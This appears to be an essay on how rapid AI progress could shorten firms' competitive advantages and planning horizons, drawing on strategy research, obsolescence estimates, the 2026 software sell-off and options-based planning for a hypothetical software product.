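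The leading AI company would also need other companies' help. In the comments on the Forethought article, Davidson gives the example of ASML, which has a strong monopoly on equipment used to make advanced chips. ASML could demand a large share of the profits from improved machines, or wait six months and deal with the trailing AI company instead. Daniel Kokotajlo replies that a company with superintelligent AI could buy ASML, hack it, or pay its suppliers to help build competing machines in under six months. He thinks such a company could outgrow the rest of the world by selling software, medicines and entertainment and using the money to build its own robot economy.

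ASML's bargaining power depends heavily on the length of the head start. If the follower will soon have similar AI, ASML loses little by waiting and can ask for a high price. But if the follower is years behind, ASML would lose years of sales by refusing the leader, and the leader would have time to replace it.

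## How fast firms in other industries could lose their position

ASML can bargain with a leading AI company because nobody else makes its most advanced machines. Most firms have weaker protection, and competitors were already weakening it long before AI. Strategy researchers usually treat a firm as having a competitive advantage while it earns a higher return on its assets than its rivals do, and study how soon the extra return disappears.

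### How long advantages lasted before AI

*Same as It Ever Was* (McNamara, Vaaler and Devers, 2003) analysed 114,191 yearly results from business units of publicly traded American corporations between 1978 and 1997. On average, about 67% of the gap between a unit's return on assets and the normal return remained a year later. A unit that earned 10 percentage points above normal one year could expect to earn about 6.7 points above normal the next.

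McNamara and colleagues tested a popular claim of the 1990s, that markets had become "hypercompetitive" and no advantage lasted long any more. If that were true, extra returns should have faded faster over time, but the estimated change in the rate of fading was almost exactly zero. Returns were least stable in the mid- to late 1980s and then steadied. The share of business units leaving their industry each year rose from 6% in 1978 to about 15% in that unstable period, dropped in the early 1990s and was back at 15% in 1997. McNamara and colleagues suspect that deregulation and freer trade caused the turbulence of the 1980s. They point out that anyone whose data stopped in 1988 could easily have mistaken it for a lasting trend.

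Wiggins and Ruefli reached the opposite conclusion two years later in *Schumpeter's ghost*. In two large samples of firms, they found that advantages had become significantly harder to sustain across a wide range of industries. Firms that stayed ahead increasingly did so through a series of short advantages instead of one long one. In a 2002 study of 6,772 firms in 40 industries over 25 years, they had found that few firms outperformed their industries and very few did so for long.

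The two teams may both be right, because they measured different things. McNamara and colleagues estimated how quickly returns moved back towards normal across all businesses, while Wiggins and Ruefli looked at how long the best performers stayed on top. The top firms in an industry could change more often even if returns, on average, moved back towards normal no faster. Other research hasn't settled the matter. Vaaler and McNamara (2010), in *Are Technology-Intensive Industries More Dynamically Competitive?*, count two earlier broad studies on each side and give their own answer in the subtitle, "No and Yes". Lindskov, Sund and Dreyer (2021), in *The Search for Hypercompetition*, followed 266 Danish firms from 1980 to 2017, a period that includes the arrival of the internet. Unusual returns lasted as long at the end as at the start, though firms' chances of survival fell slightly.

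*Performance persistence in the presence of higher-order resources* uses a mathematical model to estimate that an advantage lasts about 18 years on average. Advantages can last this long even if excess returns shrink by a third every year, because that yearly figure is an average that mixes brief good luck with lasting differences between firms. The model also allows for skills such as planning, buying other companies and forecasting. These skills help a firm replace a lost patent or brand with a new one, so it can stay ahead for much longer than any one of its advantages lasts.

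These studies give some reason to distrust the feeling that business has suddenly sped up. McNamara and colleagues quote similar complaints from the 1970s, the 1950s and the 1930s, when the industrial researcher Elton Mayo already worried about "the vastly accelerated speed of change". But none of the studies covers a period when a widely useful technology improved at several times its usual pace.

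### From a new capability to a lost customer

A better AI model has to be built into a product and adopted before it takes customers from an established firm. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, describes these early steps with an example from law. A developer creates a new language model, someone builds a legal research tool on it, and law firms then have to be persuaded to use the tool. An established seller of legal research is hurt later still, when its customers demand lower prices or leave.

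A takeoff would shorten these steps unequally. Building a product is mostly software work, so AI could speed it up a great deal. Customers could also use AI to test the product and connect it to their systems, but their managers would still have to approve it. An existing contract runs until its end date however good the alternative is. Suppose the customers have three-year contracts that end at evenly spread dates, so that the average wait is 18 months:

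| Step | Time today | Time if AI makes building 10 times faster and adoption twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Build a usable product | 12 months | 1 month |
| Customer tests and approves it | 12 months | 6 months |
| Existing contract ends | 18 months | 18 months |
| Total | 42 months | 25 months |

The durations are invented, but they show why a firm need not lose business ten times as fast when AI progresses ten times as fast. Here the established firm loses its customers only about 1.7 times as fast. If its customers paid by the month, there would be no wait for contracts to end, and the total would fall from about two years to seven months.

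A software vendor may have to cut its prices before it loses any customers. Salkunrakentaja's *Kuka tarvitsee ohjelmistoa, kun tekoäly tekee sen itse?* (2026) gives the example of a company that pays Salesforce $300 per user per month for software for managing customer relationships, or $360,000 a year for 100 users. If AI let the company build and maintain a good enough substitute for $100,000 a year, it could ask Salesforce for a large discount without building the substitute. Salesforce would keep the customer but lose much of the extra profit that made its position valuable.

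Faster change also forces firms to make risky choices more often. McNamara and colleagues imagine 100 businesses that must each choose a technology, with an 80% chance that the choice leaves performance unchanged. If they choose every five years, 64 of them are still stable after ten years. If they choose every year, only about 11 are. For 64 to remain stable with yearly choices, each choice would need almost a 96% chance of leaving performance unchanged. AI might improve managers' decisions, but it would probably improve their competitors' decisions too.

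### What protects four kinds of firm

The economist David Teece explained in 1986 why inventors often lose out. To make money from an invention, a firm needs complementary assets, such as factories, a sales force or a repair service. If the invention is easy to copy and these assets are hard to get, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the assets. The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner to American hospitals in 1973, but hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI was poorly equipped to provide. General Electric already had a large business selling and servicing medical equipment. EMI lost its lead within about six years and then left the business.

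By this reasoning, cheap and widely available AI could help an established firm, because competitors with the same AI would still lack the firm's other assets. This holds only if AI cannot also produce a substitute for those assets.

| Firm | Main protection | How AI could erode it | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | Customers' data and routines | Agents move the data and rebuild the features | Security checks and contracts |
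| Law firm | Licences to practise | A few lawyers with AI do the work of many | Courts, and clients' trust |
| Drug maker | Completed clinical trials and patents | AI finds rival drugs that avoid the patents | New trials |
| Power utility | Power stations and lines | Customers generate more of their own electricity | Construction and permits |

The software vendor is the most exposed because its main protection, the work of switching vendors, is digital. Customers who switch must move years of records, reconnect other programs and retrain staff, and AI agents could do much of this. The vendor might also keep the data but lose the more profitable part of its product. Salkunrakentaja reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2024 that business applications were essentially databases with business rules on top, and that AI agents would take over the rules. Once that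 happens, customers have less reason to keep the vendor's database.

According to Salkunrakentaja, mid-priced software products that solve a narrow problem, such as scheduling, project management or simple reporting, are most at risk of being replaced. Complex systems built around regulated data should last longer, because a mistake in one costs the customer far more than the subscription.

Licensing protects lawyers from unlicensed competitors, but a small licensed firm could still take work from a large one. Five lawyers supervising AI agents might take on a case that once needed fifty people. A corporate client could also have its own lawyers do the work with AI and hire an outside firm only for the hardest parts. So a takeoff could ruin individual firms while leaving the profession's legal monopoly intact. Large firms would probably keep an advantage when a client wants a firm with an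 established reputation, or an insured partner to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

Much of the time needed to develop a drug goes to work that AI can't do on a computer. Suppose a drug maker takes four years to find a promising drug and six to test it in people. If AI made the search ten times faster, the total would fall from 10 years to 6.4. A competitor could quickly design a similar molecule that avoids the company's patent, but it would still have to run trials, which would give the drug maker years of warning. The drug maker's laboratory would lose value faster than its approved drugs, because many others could also find candidates. Its experience in running trials might become more valuable, because there would be more candidates to test.

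The utility has the safest position, because AI can't replicate a power line and in many places the utility has a legal monopoly on delivering electricity. Its plan may still be risky. If it builds a power station for data centres that its customers later cancel or move, it could be paying for the station for decades.

Some firms could gain from the same AI progress that ruins others. If AI makes software and analysis cheap, firms can charge more for whatever remains scarce, such as electricity, clinical trial sites and perhaps a trusted lawyer's signature.

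### Share prices and sales

A company's share price can fall before the company loses any customers, because the price reflects what investors expect. Chegg's shares lost almost half their value in May 2023, but its sales fell far more gradually. Chegg reported revenue of $767 million in 2022, $716 million in 2023 and $618 million in 2024, a drop of 7% in the first year and 19% over two years. The decline later steepened, and revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was 30% lower than a year earlier.

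Investors correctly expected a severe decline at Chegg roughly two years before it happened. They had good reason to, because students could cancel their monthly subscriptions at once and use a chatbot for free, without anyone's approval.

Investors then applied similar reasoning to the whole software industry. At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released additions to its Claude Cowork tool that automated legal, financial, marketing and data work. Salkunrakentaja calls the release the latest trigger for a sell-off that had already begun. At some point in February, Salesforce's shares were down 25% since the start of the year, and those of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and financial information, were down 30%. *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 software and services index fell more than 26% between late January and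 its April low.

People called it the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service, which customers rent over the internet. Investors feared both that customers would use AI to build their own programs and that customers would employ fewer people and so pay for fewer users. A vendor that charges per user would lose 40% of its revenue from a customer that cut its staff from 100 to 60, even if the remaining staff used the software as much as before. Salkunrakentaja cites a forecast by the research company IDC that charging purely by the number of users will be obsolete by 2028, and that 70% of vendors will have switched to other ways of charging by then.

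The expected collapse hadn't come by October. On 6 October the index reached its highest level since November 2025, more than 35% above its April low. Sunil reports strong earnings at Salesforce, ServiceNow and Accenture, and analysts had raised their forecast for the industry's 2026 profit growth from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%. Security companies did especially well as customers spent more to protect themselves in the age of AI. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, had already dismissed the episode as a misguided panic.

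The recovery shows that the sell-off was premature, but it is weaker evidence that the software companies are safe. Profits can rise because a company cuts costs, so a higher profit forecast doesn't prove that customers are buying more. And a recovering share price only reflects what investors expect. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told reporters that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres may make AI coding a bigger threat to traditional software firms.

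In *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It's Not Wrong*, Selland (2026) argues that investors were early and picked the wrong target. AI companies are going after personal writing and scheduling programs first, because one person can decide to replace them and switching costs little. He expects systems that hold a company's central records, such as Salesforce and Workday, to lose ground later and one task at a time. If he is right, a large vendor's total sales could look healthy for years while customers moved their newest work elsewhere. The number of tasks customers run through the product would then be a better early warning than revenue.

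### Whether adoption would stay slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they argue that this would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use.

Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large savings came only when they rearranged the whole factory around production lines, which also meant organising, hiring and training workers differently.

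Where mistakes are dangerous, adoption is slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as criminal risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A newer tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, shows why buyers are cautious. It was sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One signal it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet recognised the illness.

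They also distinguish between trying AI and relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old, and far more people use AI now, but the distinction still matters to a firm trying to judge how soon its customers might leave. Naam's comparison of benchmark tasks with real work at Google and OpenAI supports their more general point that AI is less reliable on the job than its test scores suggest.

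Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so a product may have to learn it separately in each workplace. In slides about the essay, Narayanan argues that AI can no longer learn what it needs from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop this way, because their makers couldn't safely put many more unproven cars on the road at each stage.

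*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that adoption is slow, especially where safety matters, and that benchmarks can mislead. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down how large AI's effects could be.

A more direct challenge is that AI could do part of the work of adoption. A company that adopts a new system has to document how its staff do things, connect databases, test for errors and teach people the new routine. In the past, consultants and employees did all this, and there were never enough of them. AI agents that could do most office work could also interview staff, write the connecting software and answer questions at any hour, in thousands of companies at once. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from technologies that couldn't help with their own adoption. For example, people had to redesign factories around electric motors.

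This would remove the shortage of skilled labour, but firms would still need permission. A hospital could have an AI write its safety tests in a day and still wait months for patients' results. Managers may also be slow to approve a system that would eliminate their own departments. The argument also holds only if AI is already reliable enough to trust with the installation, and unreliability is one of the main reasons adoption is slow.

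New firms could avoid much of the delay. A company founded around AI has no old routines to change or staff to retrain, just as someone building a factory in 1910 could plan it for electric motors from the start. Its customers may also have little to learn if they buy a finished product, such as a contract or a set of accounts, and don't mind how the company made it. Established firms might then adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect and still lose their customers quickly.

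A new entrant's advantage depends on what it needs besides AI. A new accounting company might need only a few qualified people, computing power and clients willing to switch. A new drug maker would need trials, and a new utility would need land, permits and cables. Even in accounting, clients might want to see a year or two of clean audits before trusting a newcomer with their books, and AI can't produce that record any sooner.

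## How long a plan stays useful

A new accounting company may need two years of clean audits before large clients will trust it, so it has to judge now whether those clients will still be worth winning by then. Two measures help with such decisions. The planning horizon is the time beyond which expectations about the future no longer change what a firm should do today. The obsolescence rate is the chance per year that a position or plan stops being worth holding, given that it has lasted so far.

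### How far ahead a firm has to look

The idea of a planning horizon comes from research on factory scheduling. In *Production Planning Over Time*, Modigliani and Hohn (1955) asked how a factory could meet a known series of future orders at the lowest cost. Making goods early can reduce production costs, but the factory then has to store them. Under certain conditions, especially when storage is expensive, the cheapest schedule splits into separate periods, and the best plan for each period depends only on the orders within it. A manager planning the current period can then ignore later orders.

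In *Optimal Backlogging Over an Infinite Horizon*, Ghate and Smith calculate the shortest forecast that guarantees the right decision today, whatever happens afterwards. Suppose a factory's cost of capital is 10% a year and its production costs could at most double. By their formula, if storage is free, today's output can depend on orders almost seven years away. If storing an item costs 0.1% of its production cost per day, the forecast needs to cover only about two years, and at 1% per day, a little over three months.

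Obsolescence acts much like a storage cost, because it is expensive to hold goods or code that are losing value. A company that rents its computing and sells its software by the month may therefore need to forecast only a few months ahead, even if it cannot predict the next decade. A company that has to build something before it can sell anything needs a forecast that covers both the construction and the years in which it hopes to earn the money back.

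### From years of progress to months on the calendar

How long a plan lasts depends on how much AI progress it can withstand and how fast that progress comes. A company might expect customers to pay for its legal research product until general AI models have made two years of progress at the 2026 pace. The plan lasts two years at that pace, one year at twice the pace, eight months at three times and about ten weeks at ten times.

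These figures assume that the faster pace applies from the first day, but when a company adopts its plan can matter as much as the speed of progress. If progress starts at the 2026 pace and doubles in speed every year, the plan lasts about 15 months. If the pace stays the same for 18 months and then jumps tenfold, the plan lasts almost 19 months, only about five months less than it would without the takeoff. A company that adopted the same plan on the day of the jump could use it for only ten weeks.

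A planner also has to check which baseline a multiple refers to. Davidson and Houlden use the pace from 2020 to 2024, while Chan and colleagues use today's. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled. If a company calculated that its plan could tolerate two years of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace, then ten times the current pace is 20 times its baseline, and the plan would last five weeks instead of ten.

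Sytsma's assumed fourfold speed-up applies only to software. If software accounts for half of AI progress and hardware keeps its usual pace, overall progress becomes only 2.5 times as fast. The plan would then last almost ten months, rather than the six it would last if all progress were four times as fast.

Some historical evidence supports measuring a plan's life in progress instead of years. In Caballero and Jaffe's economic model (*How High Are the Giants' Shoulders*, 1993), new products take profits from older ones, so the obsolescence rate is proportional to how fast the best products improve. They tested a related idea on 12,592 American patents and more than 80,000 citations to earlier ones. An old invention's usefulness to later inventors depended more on how many new ideas had appeared since than on how many years had passed. Counting ideas instead of years reduced their model's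 squared errors by about 30%. Citations measure the use of knowledge, though, and a firm can keep its profits after inventors stop citing its patents.

### What a position is worth if it may not last

The obsolescence rate can be combined with an interest rate to put a value on a position. Consider a position that earns a steady profit for as long as it lasts. If the discount rate is *d*, a dollar due in *t* years is worth e^(−*dt*) dollars today, because the firm could invest the money elsewhere in the meantime. If the obsolescence rate is *h*, the chance that the position still exists by then is e^(−*ht*). Multiplying the two and adding up the results over all future dates gives:

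value = annual profit ÷ (*d* + *h*)

In this formula, *h* applies continuously, so a rate of 50% a year gives the position an average life of two years and a 39% chance of ending within the first year.

With an annual discount rate of 10%, a position that could never become obsolete would be worth ten years' profit. An annual obsolescence rate of 10% would reduce this to five years' profit, and a rate of 50% to 1.7 years'.

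The position is worth even less if the firm has to build something first. A delay of *L* years multiplies the value by e^(−(*d* + *h*)*L*), because the firm waits longer for its money and the position may become obsolete before it earns anything. When *h* is 10%, a two-year delay cuts the value by a third, from 5 years' profit to about 3.4. When *h* is 50%, the same delay cuts it by 70%, from 1.7 years' profit to about 0.5.

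*The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents* (Pakes and Schankerman, 1984) uses an equation of this form to value industrial research. Pakes and Schankerman estimated the obsolescence rate from patents in four European countries in the 1930s. Owners had to pay a rising annual fee to keep a patent, so they would be expected to give it up once it earned less than the fee. Pakes and Schankerman used how quickly owners gave up their patents to estimate that a patent's earnings fell at about 25% a year, with a 95% interval from 18% to 36%. In their equation, earnings shrink gradually instead of stopping suddenly, but the expected value is the same.

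Earlier researchers had mostly assumed obsolescence rates of 4% to 7%, which made research look much more profitable than it was. Pakes and Schankerman found that a firm's research spending took 1.2 to 2.5 years to start earning anything. With a 10% discount rate, an obsolescence rate of 25% and a two-year lag, the results of a research project are worth only about 1.4 times their initial annual profit.

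Other estimates of obsolescence are lower. Sytsma cites 15% a year as the standard assumption for research. Caballero and Jaffe studied 567 large American firms from 1965 to 1981 and estimated that a firm that stopped inventing would lose about 4% of its value a year relative to its industry, or about 25% in the drug industry. Firms also own factories and brands, which may be why the average firm lost value more slowly than a patent did.

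If obsolescence rose in proportion to the pace of AI progress, a tenfold speedup would raise a 4% annual rate to 40% and a 25% rate to 250%. At 250%, the average life would be under five months. Both figures are probably too high for most firms outside AI, because contracts, trials and permits would not speed up tenfold. They are more plausible for a trailing AI developer, whose customers can switch to a better model within days.

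### Data centres and chip factories

Sytsma gives construction times of 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres and 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives narrower estimates of one to two years for an ordinary AI data centre and two to three for a very large one. It puts a major upgrade to an existing chip factory at about two years and a new factory at four to five. Some projects go much faster. For example, xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

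The following table shows what such projects are worth at a 10% discount rate, measured in years of profit:

| Project | Construction time | Value if *h* is 10% | Value if *h* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | 4 months | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Data centre, fast end of Sytsma's range | 15 months | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Data centre, slow end | 5.5 years | 1.7 | 0.06 |
| Chip factory, fast end | 2.5 years | 3.0 | 0.4 |
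| Chip factory, slow end | 6.5 years | 1.4 | 0.03 |

At the higher obsolescence rate, the slowest chip factory is worth less than two weeks' profit. No company that expected that rate and had no other use for the factory would build it.

But the assets behind an obsolete plan usually have another use. A developer whose customers have moved to a competitor's model can rent its data centre to that competitor, and a takeoff could increase demand for computing so much that the data centre earns more than its owner planned. A rate of 50% may therefore be right for the plan to sell a particular model but far too high for the land, the building and the power connection.

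The chips become obsolete faster than the building but more slowly than the plan. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar grows about 1.35-fold a year. If rental prices tracked that improvement, an existing chip would rent for about a quarter less each year, although a shortage could keep prices up. A company that applies one obsolescence rate to the whole project will probably undervalue the building or overvalue the plan.

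Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year between planning and use. An extra year reduces a project's value by 18% when *h* is 10% and by 45% when it is 50%. Robots and AI-designed projects might shorten construction, though Epoch AI considers this very speculative. If they cut a two-year delay to one year, the value in the fast case would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 years' profit, still less than the position would be worth with no delay.

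### When a takeoff is only a possibility

A firm doesn't know which obsolescence rate it will face. If the rate is 10%, the slow case, its position is worth 5 years' profit. If the rate is 50%, the fast case, it is worth 1.7. A firm that gives the slow case a 70% chance and the fast case a 30% chance should therefore value the position at 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1.7, or about 4 years' profit. A two-year construction delay reduces this to 2.5.

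A firm can take a fast takeoff seriously and still have good reason to make a long plan. If a project costs three years' profit, paid at the start, and begins earning at once, it is worth doing as long as the chance of a fast takeoff is below 60%. If earnings start two years later, the limit drops to about 12%. Two firms that agree on the chance of a fast takeoff can therefore reach opposite decisions if one must build something before it can earn.

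The firm should calculate the value of its position in each case and then average the values. Averaging the two rates first gives 22%, and a value of 3.1 years' profit instead of 4. This is too low because most of the value comes from the cases in which the position lasts a long time, and an average rate makes long lives look less likely than they are.

The 30% is only an example. Most of the forecasts of very rapid progress start from the day a developer automates its research, so a firm also needs to estimate whether and when that will happen.

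An average can also hide a loss the firm could not survive. In the fast case, a firm that paid three years' profit for a project with a two-year delay would get back only half a year's profit on average. A large company with many projects could absorb the loss, but a firm that had borrowed the money might go bankrupt, so the right to stop partway could be worth paying for.

### What a firm can learn from surviving

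Surviving a year is some evidence that a firm's position is durable. The chance of surviving the first year is 61% at an obsolescence rate of 50% and 90% at a rate of 10%. A firm that initially saw a 30% chance of facing the higher rate should therefore lower that estimate to 22% after one year, 16% after two and 11% after three. The position's estimated value rises from 4 years' profit to about 4.3 after the first year, even though the position itself has not changed.

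This reasoning suits a firm that doesn't know how strong its position is in an otherwise steady market. It can badly mislead a firm facing a takeoff that hasn't begun. Suppose the obsolescence rate is 10% for the next three years and then jumps to 50%. A firm that became more confident after every quiet year would have lowered its estimate of the chance of the fast case to 11% by the day of the jump. If it started a project today that took two years to build, the project would be finished only one year before the jump. The project would be worth about 1.5 years' profit, less than half of the 3.4 that a constant 10% rate implies.

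The start date of a takeoff is unlikely to be known in advance. If there is a 20% chance each year that one begins, and the two obsolescence rates are the same as before, a position with no construction delay is worth about 3.3 years' profit. A year without a takeoff doesn't raise this figure, because the chance of one starting the next year is still 20%.

Pakes and Schankerman found that their patents lost value at a roughly constant rate, and letting the rate change as a patent aged hardly improved the fit. But their data came from a single decade, so they could not show what happens when invention speeds up. Caballero and Jaffe studied a longer period and found large changes in the rate. The yearly loss of value for firms that stopped inventing fell from 7% in the mid-1960s to 2% in the late 1970s.

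A firm worried about a takeoff should pay more attention to the pace of AI research than to its own record of survival. Even if a software vendor hasn't yet lost a customer, the doubling METR measured at Anthropic is relevant evidence for it, and its full order book is only weak evidence of what will happen after the next doubling.

### Whether to start now or wait

Faster progress also gives firms a reason to delay. If better tools are coming, a firm that waits may finish sooner than one that starts today.

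Suppose a task needs 24 months of work with today's tools, and tools four times as fast arrive after month 12. A firm that waits for them needs six months and finishes at month 18. A firm that starts now has half the work done when the new tools arrive. If all of that work carries over, the other half takes three months and the firm finishes at month 15. If half of it carries over, the firm finishes at month 16.5. If none of it does, the firm finishes at month 18, with a year of wages wasted.

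Starting early can cost more than it's worth, even when all the early work carries over. The early starter pays its team for 15 months and the other firm pays for six, so the three-month lead costs nine extra months of wages. That could be worthwhile for a company racing to sell a new product but may not be for one replacing its payroll system.

A firm that waits also risks the tools arriving late or not at all. If they come six months late, the early starter finishes in the middle of month 20 and the firm that waited finishes at month 24. If they never arrive, the early starter still finishes at month 24, while a firm that gives up waiting after a year finishes at month 36.

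Space travel has a well-known version of this problem, in which the work can't carry over at all because nobody can replace a ship's engine in flight. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calculated when travellers should leave for a distant star if ships keep getting faster. In his example, quoted on the blog Centauri Dreams, a ship leaving now would take 12,000 years to reach Barnard's Star, six light years away. If speeds double every century, travellers could wait 690 years, make the trip in 100 and arrive 790 years from now. The best departure is slightly earlier, after about 635 years with a journey of 145, according to a passage from Kennedy in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), and anyone who leaves after that arrives later.

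Kennedy therefore considers it irrational to keep waiting for fear that a faster ship will overtake the first one. There is a best time to leave, and if progress slows, leaving earlier may prove better. He wrote in a comment on Centauri Dreams that the calculation could be crucial for groups racing to settle the same world, since a group that left at the wrong time could arrive last.

Waiting a month delays the start of a task by a month, but it also shortens the task by its length times the monthly growth rate of the tools. Waiting therefore leads to an earlier finish only if the task is long enough for the saving to exceed a month. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, puts the threshold at the doubling time divided by ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times. Any task that would take less time than that with today's tools is worth starting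 now.

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath et al., 1999) had already applied this rule to computing. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a researcher should start a calculation right away if it would take less than 26 months. If it would take 41 months, the researcher can wait a year, buy a faster computer and still finish three months sooner.

Applied to a firm's 24-month task, the rule gives these results when the tools improve steadily:

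| Tools double in speed every | Longest task worth starting at once | Finish if the firm waits for the best moment | Finish if it starts now and all work carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 17 months | Month 23 | Month 15 |
| 6 months | 9 months | Month 17 | Month 11 |
| 3 months | 4 months | Month 12 | Month 8 |

Faster progress makes more tasks worth delaying if the work can't be carried over to better tools. If it can, starting now means finishing earlier in every row, assuming the firm can switch tools as better ones appear without losing time.

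AI developers face the same choice when they train a model. Epoch AI calculates that a training run longer than about 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2) makes little sense, because a developer could start later with better chips and methods and get a better model by the same date. The calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that chips improve at the rate given above. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the limit would fall to about one month, well below the three months or more that a large run can take now. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *The Longest Training Run*, put the limit at about 1.2 years if a developer can replace its chips during a run and at less than three months if it can't. *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run* derives a limit in the same way but argues that the evidence goes against Epoch AI's conclusion.

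Ordinary projects are harder to judge because nobody knows in advance how much of the work will still be usable with better tools. One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* applies Kennedy's question to writing a novel and developing software, which take many months but might soon go much faster with better AI. A novelist could probably keep the plot after changing tools, but a company might have to discard code it wrote to work around one AI model's weaknesses.

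The people doing the work also learn from it. One reader of Centauri Dreams ran a calculation for a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982 and reckoned that a $400 home computer could later have done it in under two hours. But without writing and testing the program, the reader would have learned nothing at the time. The reader added that if everyone waited for better computers, nobody would buy the current ones and manufacturers would have no money to develop the next. A single firm can ignore that problem because its purchases hardly affect how fast AI improves. A frontier developer can't, because it has to build the better tools it would be waiting for.

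## Ways to plan when the pace is unknown

A firm deciding whether to start now or wait for better tools is already planning for AI to improve, but many firms may not be doing even that. Ethan Mollick, who teaches scenario planning, wrote on One Useful Thing in 2024 that very few organisations seriously allowed for further AI progress, even when they planned a decade or more ahead. He blames talk of superintelligence, which he says nobody knows how to plan for. If managers have to choose between planning for that and not planning at all, he writes, they will always choose not to plan.

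That is one professor's impression from conversations, and it is two years old. Swiss board members surveyed in October 2023 ranked AI as the most important topic for boards, according to IMD's *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (2023). But that ranking doesn't show whether boards changed their budgets because of AI.

### Four methods and one product

Suppose a software company is deciding whether to build a product for managing factory maintenance. It would spend $100 million at the start and take a year to build the product. In the slow case, the product then earns $50 million a year for four years. In the fast case, an AI takeoff lets customers replace it after one year of sales. With a 10% discount rate, and each year's profit counted at the end of the year, the product's net present value is $44 million in the slow case and -$59 million in the fast one.

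The company's managers disagree about how likely the fast case is. On average, building the product is worth $39 million if the chance is 5% but loses $7 million if it is 50%.

In scenario planning, planners describe a few different futures in detail and ask how the company would do in each. Shell developed the method about fifty years ago, when its main unknown was the price of oil. Mollick suggests four futures for AI, in which its abilities stop improving, improve steadily, improve exponentially or surpass people's at every task. Working through them might reveal that every sales forecast in the company assumes the first or second, but it wouldn't settle the dispute or tell the managers whether to spend the $100 million.

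Stefan Michel argues in the IMD article that scenario planning no longer works because AI involves too many unknowns, and that companies should learn by using AI instead. He lists 24 technologies that affect one another and counts almost 17 million combinations. But most of those combinations would lead the software company to the same decision. It mainly needs to know how long customers would keep paying, and it can build its scenarios around that.

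A real option is the right, without the obligation, to make an investment later. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). If a firm can't get its money back and will know more later, investing today means giving up the chance to decide with better information. The firm should count the value of that chance as part of the cost of investing now.

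Suppose the software company can pay $5 million to build a prototype and keep its team together for a year, and that it will know by then which case it faces. In the fast case, it drops the product and loses only the $5 million. In the slow case, it builds the product a year late, which reduces the $44 million gain to $40 million in today's money. If the chance of the fast case is 30%, the two choices are worth:

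- building now: 0.7 × 44 − 0.3 × 59 = $13 million
- paying to wait: 0.7 × 40 − 5 = $23 million

Building now would be profitable on average, but paying to wait is worth $10 million more. Waiting is the best choice whenever the chance of the fast case is between about 14% and 88%, so a manager who puts that chance at 20% and one who puts it at 60% can support the same decision.

It is optimistic to assume that the company will know for certain after a year. If signs of a coming takeoff appeared within the year only half the time, the company would sometimes build the product anyway and suffer the same loss a year later, so waiting would be worth $15 million. If signs appeared less than about 40% of the time, building now would be better.

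Robust decision making is a method for problems in which experts can't agree on the probabilities. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it at RAND. Analysts use a computer to test a plan in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails and then change the plan to withstand them. They often compare plans by regret, which is the difference between what a decision earns in some future and what the best decision for that future would have earned. With only two futures, the software company can do this by hand:

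| Decision | Result in the slow case | Result in the fast case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $44 million gain | $59 million loss | $59 million |
| Pay to wait | $35 million gain | $5 million loss | $9 million |
| Don't build | 0 | 0 | $44 million |

Waiting again ranks best, this time without any estimate of how likely a takeoff is. A fuller analysis would also vary the takeoff's date and the product's price, and would show that the product has to sell for a little over two and a half years to earn back its cost. The managers could then ask what would make customers leave sooner than that, which is easier to investigate than the date of a takeoff. The method's weakness is that a very unlikely future can produce the largest regret, so the result can depend on which futures the managers include.

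Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan introduced discovery-driven planning in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1995. A company using it starts with the profit that would justify a project, lists everything that must be true for the project to earn it, and releases money in stages as tests confirm those assumptions. The software company might be assuming that AI agents can't rebuild its main features for less than customers pay. It could check this cheaply by having the newest model try to rebuild them, and repeat the test whenever a better model came out.

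The company would then be tracking the effect of AI progress that could hurt it, whatever anyone called that progress. But each test covers only the models that exist that day, so the product could pass every test until the money was spent and then fail the next. Paying for the work in four stages of $25 million each would limit the loss, provided the company tested at least as often as it paid.

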